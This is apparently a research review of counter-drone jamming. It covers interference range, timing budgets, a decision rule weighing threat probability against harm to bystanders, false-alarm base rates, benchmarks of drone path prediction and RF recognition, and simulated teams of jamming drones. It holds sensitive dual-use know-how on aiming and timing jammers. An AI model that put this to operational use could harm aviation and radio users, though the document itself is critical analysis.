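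EUROCONTROL's *Does Radio Frequency Interference to Satellite Navigation pose an increasing threat* (2021) reported effects on civil aircraft up to 300 kilometres from conflict zones. It named jamming aimed at battlefield drones as a likely cause and judged the use of jamming disproportionate to military need. RNT Foundation's *Dangerous & Costly to Airlines* describes a suggestion, made at a EUROCONTROL event, that warring parties limit their jammers to 10 watts instead of the usual 100, which would supposedly work just as well. That would cut the interference tenfold everywhere. But according to EUROCONTROL's testing guidelines, the horizon generally limits the range of any jammer above 5 watts, so the affected airspace would hardly shrink. The lower power would help receivers that can withstand more interference than the required minimum.

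Directional antennas reduce the area that jamming affects, but they leak some power to the sides and back. EUROCONTROL therefore recommends that testers publish one range for the main beam and another for everywhere else. In its example, the range is 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) inside an 80-degree sector and 10 nautical miles in all other directions. The affected area is still over a quarter of what it would be if the antenna radiated at full strength in every direction. The defenders may also be inside it. *An Autonomous Drone System with Jamming and Relative Positioning Capabilities* (2022) describes an outdoor experiment in which a drone that jammed another's satellite navigation also received signals from fewer satellites itself.

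### What prediction adds

A team with a directional antenna can use the predicted path to aim it. The 20-second prediction in the previous section had a typical error of 102 metres. At 1 kilometre, a sideways error of that size is an angle of about 6 degrees. A beam that reaches 10 degrees either side covers 176 metres to the left and right at that distance, so the drone would be inside it about 92 per cent of the time. If the error were twice as large, a typical miss would be about 12 degrees, and the drone would be inside the beam only about 61 per cent of the time.

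But a team with a working radar doesn't need to aim 20 seconds ahead. With a new reading every second, the typical error in the example is 5 metres, or 0.3 degrees at 1 kilometre. Prediction matters for aiming mainly when the track is new or the target is very close. In *Cooperative Simultaneous Tracking and Jamming for Disabling a Rogue Drone*, Papaioannou, Kolios and colleagues simulated four drones that turn their antennas every second towards the predicted position of a fifth. Each beam reaches 40 degrees either side, and a target outside it receives no interference. In one run the target received relatively little power for the first three seconds because the estimate of its position was still poor. The jamming drones had started only about 8 to 14 metres away, and at 10 metres an error of 8.4 metres is enough for even this wide beam to miss.

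Prediction is more useful for timing and for choosing between jammers. Suppose a site has a jammer on its northern edge, whose beam would continue over a hospital, and another on its western edge, whose beam would cross empty fields. The drone is within reach of the northern jammer now, and the software predicts it will come within reach of the western one in 20 seconds. If the team trusts the prediction, it can wait and avoid sending a beam over the hospital. But an error of 102 metres along the path is about 7 seconds of flight at 15 metres per second, so the wait could easily be 13 seconds or 27.

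The strength of the jamming is less sensitive to such errors. If the pilot is 3 kilometres from the drone and the team expects the drone to be 1 kilometre from the jammer, the expected ratio is 9. An error of 102 metres in the drone's distance from the jammer would change the ratio to 7.4 or 11.2, and the jamming would probably have the same effect at either value.

### How many seconds there are

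The time available is the distance from where the sensors detect the drone to the last point where jamming can usefully begin, divided by the drone's speed. The table assumes that the drone flies straight in and that jamming must begin by the time it is 1 kilometre away.

| Drone's speed | Time if detected at 2 km | Time if detected at 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 67 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 30 m/s | 33 seconds | 17 seconds |
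| 50 m/s | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |

Every step between detection and jamming, including any approval by a person, has to fit into this time. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier design study which found that defences could respond efficiently when the range was over 4,000 feet, or about 1,200 metres. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers that distance in 24 seconds.

The 1-kilometre limit also depends on speed. Wang and colleagues note that jamming can take a long time to work, and the drone's lost-link timer may add to the delay. If the total delay is 5 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres further, and one flying at 50 metres per second travels 250 metres. The team therefore has to start jamming earlier against the faster drone, which already leaves it less time.

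Some alternatives to jamming also need more time than a fast drone allows. Autonomy Global's *FIFA's World Cup Will Be America's Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test*, a trade-press article, reports that observation drones at the Super Bowl let federal agents see suspected pilots within about 60 seconds. If that minute starts at detection, the agents have 7 seconds to judge the pilot of the slowest drone in the table's middle column. For a drone flying at 30 metres per second, they would see the pilot 27 seconds too late.

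### A rule for deciding

A team that waits learns more about the drone and gets a higher jamming-to-signal ratio, but has less time left to act. Decision theory gives a simple way to describe the choice at any moment. Let p be the probability that the drone is a threat, q the probability that jamming would stop it if it is a threat, and L the loss that stopping it would prevent. K is the collateral harm to other users of the spectrum whenever the jammer runs. H is the harm done by jamming a harmless aircraft, for example by bringing it down on somebody.

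If the team does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it jams, the expected loss is p(1 − q)L + K + (1 − p)H, because the jamming may fail, the collateral cost is certain, and the drone may turn out to be harmless. Jamming is the better choice when

p·q·L > K + (1 − p)·H

This gives a threshold for p:

p > (K + H) / (qL + H)

Only the ratios between L, H and K matter, so they can be measured in any common unit. If L = 100, H = 20, K = 5 and jamming works 60 per cent of the time, the threshold is 25/80, or 0.31. The next table adds a case in which the collateral damage is eight times higher, perhaps because an airport is nearby.

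| Chance that jamming works (q) | Threshold for p when K = 5 | Threshold for p when K = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | never |
| 0 | never | never |

Jamming that cannot work is not worth its risks, however likely the drone is to be an attacker. With K = 5, the team should not jam even a drone that is certain to be an attacker unless q is above 0.05. This matters most for a drone on a programmed route, because a control-link jammer may have no effect on it while still disrupting other radio users.

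The chance that a drone will fly over the crowd is only part of p. In the previous section, a predicted path through the middle of the concert ground gave a 38 per cent chance of an overflight at 20 seconds. If half of all drones on such a path were hostile, p would be 0.19, below every threshold in the table. A perfect path prediction would raise p to 0.5.

The rule also ignores other ways of stopping the drone. If the police have an even chance of finding the pilot in time, half of the loss that jamming might have prevented would, on average, be prevented without it. The threshold at q = 0.6 and K = 5 then rises from 0.31 to 0.50. This may help explain why American agents use technical countermeasures sparingly. Autonomy Global reports that the FBI used them about 175 times against more than 1,400 illegal drones detected at major events, or roughly one in eight.

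A more basic objection is that the rule lets a large enough L justify any amount of harm to bystanders, K. With L = 1,000 and K = 400, the team should jam whenever p is above 0.68, even if the 400 stands for an aircraft losing its navigation on approach. Some engineers limit the harm instead. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Unauthorized UAV Countermeasure for Low-Altitude Economy*, calculate how a mobile-network base station could jam drones while keeping every legitimate user's data rate above a set minimum. Papaioannou and colleagues likewise cap the interference that their drones may cause one another.

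A fixed limit seems the better choice where the harm could be fatal, since the team has no agreed way to quantify that harm in half a minute. The limit's reliability still depends on the accuracy of the information behind it. Li and colleagues assume that the base station knows every radio channel perfectly, including the channel to the unauthorised drone, and they test their method only in simulation.

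### Why most alarms are false

p depends heavily on how rare attackers are. Suppose a system follows 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.5 real alarms and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of alarms are real (p ≈ 0.09), far below the threshold of 0.31.

A team that jammed on every alarm would do much more harm than good. With q = 0.6 and K = 5, it would prevent 570 units of loss over the 10,000 tracks, but cause 547 units of collateral harm and 1,998 units of harm to harmless aircraft, a total of about four and a half times the benefit.

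Better detection would barely help, because even if the system caught all 10 hostile drones, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. To raise that share to 31 per cent, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. They could also check each alarm with a second sensor. If that sensor performed equally well and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 90 per cent of the alarms that passed both would be real. But a harmless drone that triggers one sensor may well trigger the other. If half of the false alarms also triggered the second sensor, only 15 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real.

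The 2026 football World Cup in North America gives some idea of how many intruding drones are malicious. The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter closed airspace around the US venues, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the FBI had seized over 500 drones by early July and that very few of their pilots were malicious. Law enforcement sources also told the Miami Herald that the pilots cited by the FBI were hobbyists who did not appear to intend harm.

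"Very few" is too vague for the calculation. If 10 of 1,600 drones were hostile, 37 per cent of the example system's alarms would be correct, and the rule would favour jamming at q = 0.6. If only one were hostile, less than 6 per cent would be correct, and the rule would weigh strongly against jamming. Nobody can measure such a small number reliably from one tournament, and the next event may attract different people.

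### The inputs nobody can measure well

DroneLife (2026), a trade publication, defends the government's decision to treat every unauthorised drone at the World Cup as a potential threat, arguing that security staff cannot determine a pilot's intent once the drone is in protected airspace. This is a fair reason to investigate every drone but a poor reason to jam every drone, because not knowing the pilot's intent leaves p close to the very low base rate.

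Published measurements of q are limited. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports that jamming disconnected a drone in 95 per cent of 20 trials at distances up to 50 metres. In the one exception the jammer was switched off, so the jamming itself never failed. But 19 successes in 19 trials are still compatible with a true rate of about 85 per cent. In some of the trials the drone was on the ground. The tested distances are also short, since a drone flying at 15 metres per second would reach a target 50 metres away in about 3 seconds.

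A disconnected drone may also continue along its route and still cause the loss. In the rule, q is the chance of success against hostile drones, whose makers may have prepared them for jamming, whereas tests usually involve ordinary commercial models. Evidence that raises p can even lower q. For example, a drone without a detectable radio link is probably more suspicious than one that broadcasts its position, but it may have no link to jam.

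L and H depend on what the drone carries, which the team cannot tell from its track, and on where it would come down and how many people are there. The ratio of L to H also depends on a value judgement about how much risk to impose on bystanders to prevent an attack, which cannot be settled with sensor data.

Planners can do the most advance work on K, because they largely know the terrain and the neighbouring users of the spectrum before the drone arrives. EUROCONTROL's testing guidelines recommend that organisers map the affected area at different altitudes, agree with air traffic control on what would make them stop, and keep the person who can stop the test reachable throughout. Much of this would transfer to a fixed site, although a mobile team may not have time for it. The guidelines cover only satellite navigation, so planners would have to assess other radio services separately. K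 also grows with the time the jammer runs, which can be minutes if the drone hovers until its link returns.

The case for automation therefore varies between parts of the decision. Software can calculate distances, the time left and the forbidden directions faster and more reliably than a person can. It can also compare p with a threshold, but the result may depend entirely on a guess about q. If q could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold with K = 5 lies between 0.63 and 0.31. A drone with p = 0.45 passes the test if q is 0.6 and fails it if q is 0.2. Software with q fixed at 0.6 would jam that drone and, if the guess was wrong, repeat the mistake on every similar track.

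A more careful design would apply the rule across the whole plausible range and act alone only when every value gives the same answer. It would refer the remaining cases to a person, who cannot measure q or L any better but may be able to phone the organisers and ask whether their film crew is flying a drone. There could be time for that call in 67 seconds but probably not in 20, so planners would have to set a default in advance for fast drones.

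## Laboratory tests of path prediction and drone recognition

The probability p in the decision rule depends partly on how well software predicts a drone's path and recognises its type. Researchers test both on recorded or simulated flights, for which they know the drone's path and model. The prediction tests described here cover at most the next five seconds, whereas the concert team had 30 seconds to decide.

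### Average and final displacement error

The displacement error is the distance between the predicted and the actual position at the same moment. Suppose the software predicts that the quadcopter will keep flying at 15 metres per second, but the pilot brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops after five seconds. The prediction is wrong by 1.5 metres after one second, then by 6, 13.5, 24 and 37.5 metres. The average displacement error is the mean of these errors, 16.5 metres, and the final displacement error is the last one, 37.5 metres. Researchers average each measure over all the test flights.

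The average error depends on how often the researchers compare the two positions. At ten comparisons a second, the same flight would have an average error of 12.9 metres, but its final error would still be 37.5 metres. Some studies report the root-mean-square error, which squares the errors before averaging and so gives more weight to large ones. Errors of 1 and 7 metres have a mean of 4 metres but a root-mean-square error of 5 metres.

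### Five seconds ahead

*Label-Free Long-Horizon 3D UAV Trajectory Prediction via Motion-Aligned RGB and Event Cues* uses MMAUD, a public set of recordings made on rooftops and in car parks. Four DJI drone models fly within 30 metres of the sensors in one part of the data and up to 100 metres away in the other. Predictors normally learn from exact positions measured by a costly laser tracker. The label-free method gets approximate positions from cheaper laser scanners and corrects them by matching them to movement in the video. Once trained, it needs only a camera. The researchers simulated the "event" data from ordinary video.

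Without manual labels, the method had a five-second root-mean-square error of 6.20 metres by day, against 6.29 for the best rival, which combines a camera with microphones. According to the abstract, the method cuts the error by around 40 per cent without manual labels, but that figure fits a second version of the same network, which learned from the laser tracker's positions and reached 3.85 metres. The network seems good, but it needs accurate positions to learn from.

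Each rival located the drone and then extended its path in a straight line. The label-free version estimated the drone's present position slightly less accurately than the best rival (an error of 1.95 metres against 1.68), but its prediction for five seconds later was marginally more accurate, so learning how drones move probably helped a little. At night the label-free version's five-second error rose to 15.04 metres, compared with 10.79 for the best microphone-only method. But the microphone methods have the same errors by night as by day, to the centimetre, so the researchers probably reused the daytime results.

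Gao and colleagues used the same recordings for their network, which estimates a drone's current position rather than its future path. Its position error was 1.67 metres, compared with 2.79 metres for a Kalman filter using laser data alone. The test is interesting mainly because the training data did not include the drone, a DJI M300. However, the M300 is much bigger than the three drone models used for training, which probably makes it easier for laser scanners to find. Training the network on large drones and testing it on a small one would be harder.

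Their results also show that forecasting needs an accurate speed estimate as well as an accurate position. Before smoothing, the network's position error was 1.78 metres but its speed error was 5.26 metres per second, which would put a five-second forecast off by about 26 metres. Smoothing cut the speed error to 1.38 metres per second. One smoothing step replaces a suspect position with the average of the positions in the frames before and after it, so a live system would have to wait for the later frames.

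Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested path prediction entirely in simulation in *UAV-MM3D*. They flew simulated versions of seven real drones through towns from a driving simulator, mostly 20 to 60 metres from the sensors, in eight kinds of weather and lighting. The software used one second of tracking data to predict each drone's path over the next five seconds. The error at the end of those five seconds was 58.96 metres for a Kalman filter, 27.84 for a recurrent network (an LSTM) and 26.94 for their own model, which also uses camera images.

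The Kalman filter's error of 9.85 metres after one second is suspiciously large. If the filter had started with the drone's exact position and velocity, an error that large would require the drone to accelerate at about 20 metres per second squared, or twice gravity. More likely, the filter started with a poor estimate of velocity, or the simulated drones changed course abruptly at their waypoints. The drones also all flew flattened ovals, a shape that a network can learn but a simple filter cannot. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against Kalman filters. The gain from adding images was only about 3 per cent.

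At the other extreme, *AeroCast* (Ullah and Baca, 2026) reports a final error of 0.099 metres over the same five seconds. Ullah and Baca flew a 27-gram quadcopter in a room measuring 6 by 4 by 2 metres, where motion-capture cameras located it to within a millimetre. Simulated flights made up 43 per cent of the data. At the average speed of 0.69 metres per second, a drone covers about 3.5 metres in five seconds, so the error is about 3 per cent of the distance flown. Most flights followed regular shapes such as circles and figures of eight. On random paths the final error was 0.386 metres, about four times the overall figure.

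| Test data | Flights | Seconds ahead | Comparison method | Best learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAUD, by day | Real, up to 100 m away | 5 | 6.29 m | 3.85 m (6.20 m label-free) |
| UAV-MM3D | Simulated | 5 | 58.96 m (Kalman) | 26.94 m |
| AeroCast | Indoor, 43% simulated | 5 | 0.190 m (recurrent network) | 0.099 m |

The errors of the best models differ by a factor of about 270, mostly because they were tested with different drones, speeds and spaces. Errors in metres are useful for comparing methods on the same data, but a buyer cannot use them to predict a system's error at 750 metres.

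Ullah and Baca are unusual in also testing whether their model's stated uncertainty is right. The model gives a range for each future position, and they count how often the true position falls within set distances of the prediction, from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations. Averaged over those distances, a well-calibrated model's ranges should hold the true position about 75 per cent of the time. The average gap between the stated and actual share was 65 percentage points, so the ranges must have been far too narrow, holding the true position only about a tenth of the time. This is a serious fault, although the model's predicted positions were very accurate. The four rival models' ranges were about as badly calibrated.

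### Less than a second ahead

Hari Prasanth and colleagues tested their rotor-speed filter on FRED, about seven hours of recordings of five drone models made with ordinary and event cameras. Errors on FRED are in pixels, and the distance a pixel represents depends on how far away the drone is. If the camera's view were 90 degrees wide, an error of 78 pixels in its 1,280-pixel-wide image would be about 6 metres for a drone 50 metres away and 24 metres for one 200 metres away.

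Adding rotor speed to a plain Kalman filter reduced the final error from 32.8 to 31.2 pixels at 0.4 seconds and from 81.5 to 77.8 pixels at 0.8 seconds, a drop of about 5 per cent in both cases. The filter received the drone's true position in each past frame, so the test did not include the errors a real detector would make.

The finding that plain extrapolation beat the learned models is only partly supported. At 0.4 seconds the final error was 32.9 pixels for extrapolation and 45.2 for the best learned model, but at 0.8 seconds the two were nearly equal, at 83.3 and 83.9. The gap in average error is very large, but the published averages for the learned models are about 2.6 to 3.7 times their final errors. Because errors normally grow with time, the average would normally be lower than the final error. Nyblom, Ovrén and Gustafsson (2026), in *Residual Kalman Dynamics for Event-Based UAV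 Forecasting*, point out this inconsistency and could not confirm a correction with the researchers who published the figures.

Nyblom and colleagues, who work at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, kept the Kalman filter and trained a network to correct it by predicting the drone's acceleration. With event-camera images, the final error fell by about a third, from 37.3 to 24.7 pixels at 0.4 seconds and from 94.7 to 62.0 pixels at 0.8 seconds. This gain is much larger than the one from rotor speed, though the two studies used slightly different procedures.

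They then checked what the network might be learning. The drone's position in the image and its velocity alone could predict about a quarter of the variation in its future acceleration. Drones near the edge tended to turn back towards the middle, and fast ones tended to slow down, as one would expect if the pilots were trying to stay in front of the camera. An intruder has no reason to do this, so software that learned the pattern might predict a turn when the drone was flying straight on towards the crowd.

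To weaken the effect, they removed the half of the training examples that contributed most to the pattern. Compared with training on a random half, this raised the final error at 0.8 seconds by about 19 per cent for a model that used only past positions, and by 8 or 9 per cent for models that also used event images. The images therefore seem to contain useful information about what the drone will do next. The researchers call this a stress test and do not treat it as evidence that the models would work elsewhere.

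### Recognising the type by radio

Published accuracies for recognising drones by their radio signals are often above 95 per cent. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, argues that many are inflated by the way researchers divide their data. They typically cut a few long recordings into thousands of short segments and assign these at random to training and testing. Segments of one recording share background Wi-Fi and reflections from buildings, so the software can score well by recognising the recording instead of the drone.

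Shulman tested this on DroneRF, a public dataset, by training a standard classifier to tell two drone models apart. The results were scored with F1, which combines how many drones of a type the software finds with how often it is right when it names that type. F1 was 0.74 when segments of the recordings were divided at random between training and testing. It fell to 0.46, about what guessing would achieve, when Shulman kept whole recordings out of training. The test had only four recordings of each model and used a fairly simple classifier, so a better classifier trained on more data might score higher. But the classifier had already trained on other recordings of both models, and recognising an unfamiliar model ought to be harder.

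Performance fell less when the software only had to detect that some drone was present. With the threshold set to raise false alarms 1 per cent of the time, it detected 72 per cent of drone segments on average, compared with 76 per cent under the random division. The rate varied greatly depending on the recordings used for testing, with a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. Even the 72 per cent average is probably optimistic, because DroneRF has only one background recording and the software had been trained on part of it. The example in the previous section assumed 95 per cent detection at the same false-alarm rate.

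### Drones absent from training

Software that can only choose from a fixed list of drone types will label an unfamiliar drone as a familiar one, often with high confidence. Open-set recognition allows the software to label it "unknown" instead. In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) trained a network on radio signals from 18 drone types and tested it on six others. The network turns each signal into a point, and signals from the same type form a cluster. It labels a new signal "unknown" if the point lies unusually far from every cluster, using a threshold of three standard deviations.

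They report that the network rejected the unseen types, but they show this in a chart without giving an overall rate. They also grouped the rejected signals into possible new types, and 92 per cent of the signals fell in a group dominated by their own type. One type dominated two groups, so a library built this way could list one new drone as two. The split probably occurred because the drone transmits differently when it hovers, records video or navigates.

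Learning the new types caused a bigger problem. When the researchers updated the network with only new signals, its accuracy on the old types fell from near-perfect to zero. Keeping five stored examples of each old type restored it to 100 per cent, with about 98 per cent on the new types. Updating a system in service to recognise new drones could therefore leave it unable to recognise older ones. All the results come from one fixed division into known and unknown types, and the perfect score is a reason to ask Shulman's question about shared recordings.

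*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports 95.12 per cent accuracy for 25 known types and 96.08 per cent in the open-set test, using data from DroneRFa. According to *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (2025), the signals for each type in that dataset come from a single drone, 20 to 150 metres away. Individual transmitters differ slightly even within one model, so the software may have learned to recognise particular aircraft, and its accuracy on another drone of the same model is uncertain.

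Newer data allow a fairer test. *A Multi-Scenario UAV RF Dataset with Real-World Acquisition and Signal Processing Benchmarking* (2026) contains recordings of 26 drones of eight models, made on different days with different receivers, indoors and outdoors, some with Wi-Fi interference. Researchers can therefore hold out all the recordings from one day or one receiver for testing. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) goes further by reporting live trials on a different product from the one used for training. However, both products are from the same manufacturer, and the software only has to detect a drone's video signal, not name the type.

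### Weak signals and other aircraft

Accuracy also falls with distance. *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) describes a classifier that was right 96.3 per cent of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, a signal about 300 times as strong as the noise. It became less accurate as the signal weakened, and the recordings contained no interference from other transmitters. A concert team would like to identify a drone about a kilometre away. If a receiver gets 25 decibels from a drone at 100 metres, the free-space rule gives only 5 decibels at a kilometre, a signal about three times as strong as the noise.

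Recognising drones is also difficult because a receiver in a city mostly picks up signals unrelated to them. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) is more realistic in this respect. Its software first separates drones from eight other kinds of signal, including three kinds of radar, and then chooses among seven drone types.

Birds are hard to tell from small drones on radar because their echoes are about equally strong, according to experiments cited in *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). *μDopplerTag* (2026) studies drones fitted with tags that mark their radar echo, but this relies on the owner's cooperation. The prediction tests avoid the problem. On FRED, for example, the software starts with the outline of an object already known to be a drone, so it is never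 penalised for tracking a bird. Misidentification would be more serious with a helicopter or light aircraft near the site, since jamming could affect its navigation.

### Does knowing the type improve the prediction?

Knowing a drone's type should improve path prediction for the first several seconds, as the earlier comparison of a quadcopter with a fixed-wing drone suggested. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would run one predictor three times on the same flights, with no type, with the type the software recognised and with the true type. Comparing the first two runs would show how much recognition helps in practice, and comparing the last two would show how much accuracy is lost to recognition errors.

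The label-free network tested on MMAUD comes closest. It uses the drone's recognised class to convert a position in the picture into a position in space, because a small drone nearby can look the same as a large one far away. The researchers removed four other parts of the system in turn to measure what each contributed, but they did not test the effect of removing the class. Zou and colleagues' model uses camera images that show the drone's shape, and it did slightly better than the recurrent network, whose input does not include shape. But the two models also differ in design, so the 0.9-metre gain cannot be credited to recognition.

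### Jammed drones and the cost of errors

These benchmarks contain ordinary flights, with the pilot or autopilot in control throughout. A predictor trained on them has no examples of what a drone does after its link fails. Once the jammer starts, the drone's path depends largely on its lost-link behaviour, and its earlier movements are a poor guide to that. This is when the team would most need a prediction, to judge whether the jamming had worked. Training data from jammed flights would help, but would have to cover many combinations of drone model, software and owner's settings.

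Displacement error also depends only on the size of a miss, not its direction. Suppose a drone is going to pass 10 metres outside the concert ground. One predictor places it 20 metres too far along its path, still outside, and the team does nothing. Another has a lower error but places the drone 15 metres too far to the side, over the crowd, so the team needlessly jams a harmless drone.

Recognition scores have the same weakness. Accuracy penalises confusing two similar quadcopters as much as confusing a quadcopter with a fixed-wing drone, although only the second mistake is likely to make the team expect the wrong response to jamming. Researchers could score both kinds of software with the losses L, H and K from the decision rule, by counting how often each program would have led a team to jam wrongly or wait too long. The ranking of methods might then change, and it would probably differ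 between an airport and an open field.

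## Simulations, field experiments and official trials of jamming systems

None of the tests in the previous section included a jammer. The clearest published example of trajectory prediction controlling a jammer comes from the University of Cyprus, where researchers have worked since at least 2020 on drones that pursue and jam other drones. Their planning papers test the prediction and the coordination between drones in simulation. Two hardware papers describe outdoor flights by a single pursuer, which starts jamming when its target is close enough.

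### How the simulated pursuers decide

In the 2020 simulation by Papaioannou and colleagues, four pursuers aim directional antennas at the predicted position of a target. Every second, each pursuer runs a cycle that begins with a particle filter, which represents the target by many guesses about its position and velocity. The software moves each guess forward by one second, adds some random acceleration, and averages the guesses to predict the target's position.

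The pursuer then evaluates 18 possible moves, of 1, 3 or 5 metres in any of six directions, and keeps only those from which its sensor would have a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting the target. The simulated sensor has a 99 per cent chance of detection within 2 metres, and this falls by two percentage points for each further metre, so the pursuer has to end up within about 11.5 metres of the target's predicted position.

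Next, the software chooses the pursuer's move and power setting together, looking for the combination that delivers the most power to the predicted position. There are five power settings, including off. The software rejects any combination that would push interference above a fixed limit, either at the pursuer or at a teammate whose move and power are already set. The pursuer then moves, transmits and takes new readings, which include 15 false ones on average. The software cannot identify the genuine reading, so it gives more weight to the guesses that best explain the whole set. Finally, the pursuers merge their estimates.

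The pursuers choose one after another because a joint choice would take too long. Each second, a pursuer has up to 90 combinations of move and power, so four pursuers choosing jointly would have up to about 66 million plans to check. If they take turns, they have at most 360 combinations to check. The resulting plan may not be the best one, because the first pursuer chooses before the others do.

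In 50 trials of 50 seconds each, with the power held constant, the researchers compared this method with one that ignores interference. The second method delivered about 1.5 times as much power to the target and tracked it 0.3 metres more accurately, because its pursuers could crowd around the target. But they also jammed one another so strongly that the researchers count the result as a failure. With the interference limit, the power at the target rose markedly between two and eight pursuers and then levelled off, because the extra ones found no position within the limit and either switched off or moved away.

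Papaioannou, Kolios and Ellinas simulated a target that can disappear behind an obstacle in *Downing a Rogue Drone with a Team of Aerial Radio Signal Jammers* (2021). Each of three pursuers estimates the probability that the target is present, and acts on the predicted position only if that probability is above one half. In one run, an obstacle hid the target for four seconds. During the second of these, the team wrongly estimated that the target was still there, and it corrected the mistake a second later.

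These pursuers detect the target with the same transmission that jams it. A pursuer that lowers its power to spare a teammate is therefore less likely to detect the target, and the team's prediction gets worse along with its jamming. When the researchers widened the beams from 60 to 120 degrees, pursuers with only 11 possible moves jammed one another more often, turned their power down and tracked the target less accurately. Pursuers with 79 possible moves coped much better, because they could usually find a position outside their teammates' beams.

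### Planning several seconds ahead

The 2020 and 2021 planners look one second ahead. In 2022, Papaioannou and colleagues extended this to between three and five seconds. Each pursuer plans a series of moves, carries out the first, takes a new reading and plans again, a method called model predictive control.

These pursuers radiate equally in all directions, and any target or teammate within 20 metres of one counts as jammed. The ideal formation therefore has every pursuer within 20 metres of the target and more than 20 metres from every other pursuer. At most twelve pursuers can fit in such a formation, and twelve fit only if they are spaced almost evenly around the target, about 21 metres apart. The planner weighs avoiding mutual jamming against jamming the target, so it sometimes accepts mutual jamming. With nine pursuers, about two cases still occurred per second, even when the researchers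 gave more weight to avoiding them.

To speed up the calculation, the planner replaces the 20-metre sphere around each pursuer with a twelve-sided solid that fits inside it, with faces only about 16 metres from the centre. Any target inside the solid is also inside the sphere, so the approximation is cautious about whether the target is jammed. But the planner may treat a teammate 17 metres away as safe, even though the model counts any pursuer within 20 metres of another as jammed.

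Here too, taking turns saves time. With seven pursuers planning five seconds ahead, the joint calculation took 8.4 seconds on an ordinary computer, so the plan would have been out of date by the time it was finished. The turn-taking version took 0.08 seconds, probably for each pursuer, because the time hardly rises with the size of the team. If so, all seven would need about 0.55 seconds. They would also have to exchange about 1,550 numbers every second, and the researchers assume that an ordinary wireless link can carry these while the jammers are running.

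### Why the simulated chase is easy

The 2022 pursuers have information that no defender would have. Their forecast equation includes the force that the target is about to apply, and their plan pulls them towards the region where the target is going. Only random noise is left to predict. If a pursuer knew the target's present position and velocity exactly, this noise would put its five-second forecast off by about 3.8 metres along each axis, well within the range of a jammer that reaches 20 metres in every direction. An unknown manoeuvre by a real pilot would add to the error, which reached about 9 metres with the gentle manoeuvre in the concert example.

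The repeated trials also start with the pursuers already close to the target, within 5 metres in the 2020 trials, 20 metres in 2021 and 25 or 30 metres in 2022. Getting that close is a large part of the problem. The 2022 pursuers can fly at 20 metres per second and the target at 15, so a pursuer that started 300 metres behind would need about a minute to catch up, but the drone in the concert example reaches the crowd 50 seconds after the sensors identify it.

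In all three simulations, jamming does not affect the target's flight, and the researchers add up the power the target receives or the seconds it spends within range. The simulations also leave out the pilot's transmitter, so the researchers cannot calculate the jamming-to-signal ratio. The results show that software can keep several jammers near a moving target without the jammers disabling one another, but they provide very little evidence about whether jamming would stop the target.

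### Several targets, and learning by trial and error

Valianti, Papaioannou and colleagues planned for several targets at once in *Multi-Agent Coordinated Interception of Multiple Rogue Drones* (2020) and compared central planning with planning by each pursuer in *Multi-Agent Coordinated Close-in Jamming for Disabling a Rogue Drone* (2021). Both simulations are two-dimensional and have no obstacles.

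The group then turned to reinforcement learning, in which simulated pursuers improve by trial and error according to a numerical reward. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Rogue Drone Interception* (2023), Valianti, Malialis and colleagues also accounted for interference reaching surrounding communication systems. Their simulation comes closest to the decision a security team faces, because it includes part of K, the harm to other users of the spectrum. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Jamming of Multiple Rogue Drones Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the interference limit again protects only the other pursuers.

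*Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Valianti, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the jammer and deals with the earlier step of finding the targets. In the simulation, four pursuers search a square 50 metres wide for two drones that fly in straight lines at constant speed. Each pursuer can detect a drone only within 5 metres, so together they cover about an eighth of the area at any moment. After 100,000 training rounds of 30 seconds, or about 35 days of simulated flying, the pursuers scored about 95 per cent of the best possible result, which would require knowing the targets' paths in advance. This is a good result for the method, but a site 500 metres wide would have 100 times the area, and real intruders change direction. The researchers plan to combine the search with their jamming work and test both outdoors.

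### What the group has flown

*HorizonBlock* (Souli, Makrigiorgis and colleagues, 2020) describes a real pursuer that takes off after a ground system raises the alarm. A neural network trained on about 700 pictures of drones finds the target in the camera image, and the pursuer steers by simple rules. It moves closer if the target fills less than 6 per cent of the image, backs away if the target fills more than 10 per cent, and turns, climbs or descends to keep the target near the middle.

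These rules respond to the target's current position and do not predict its movement. A drone crossing 20 metres in front of the pursuer at 15 metres per second would shift 37 degrees in the pursuer's view in one second, and the researchers found that the speed of their image processing limited tracking, especially of faster drones. They give the jamming range as 20 metres with a clear line of sight, because a more powerful transmitter would have been too heavy. They ran several tracking and interception experiments but do not report a success rate. The 2022 simulation paper cites this prototype as experimental confirmation that a jammed drone lands by itself, but *HorizonBlock* describes no such landing.

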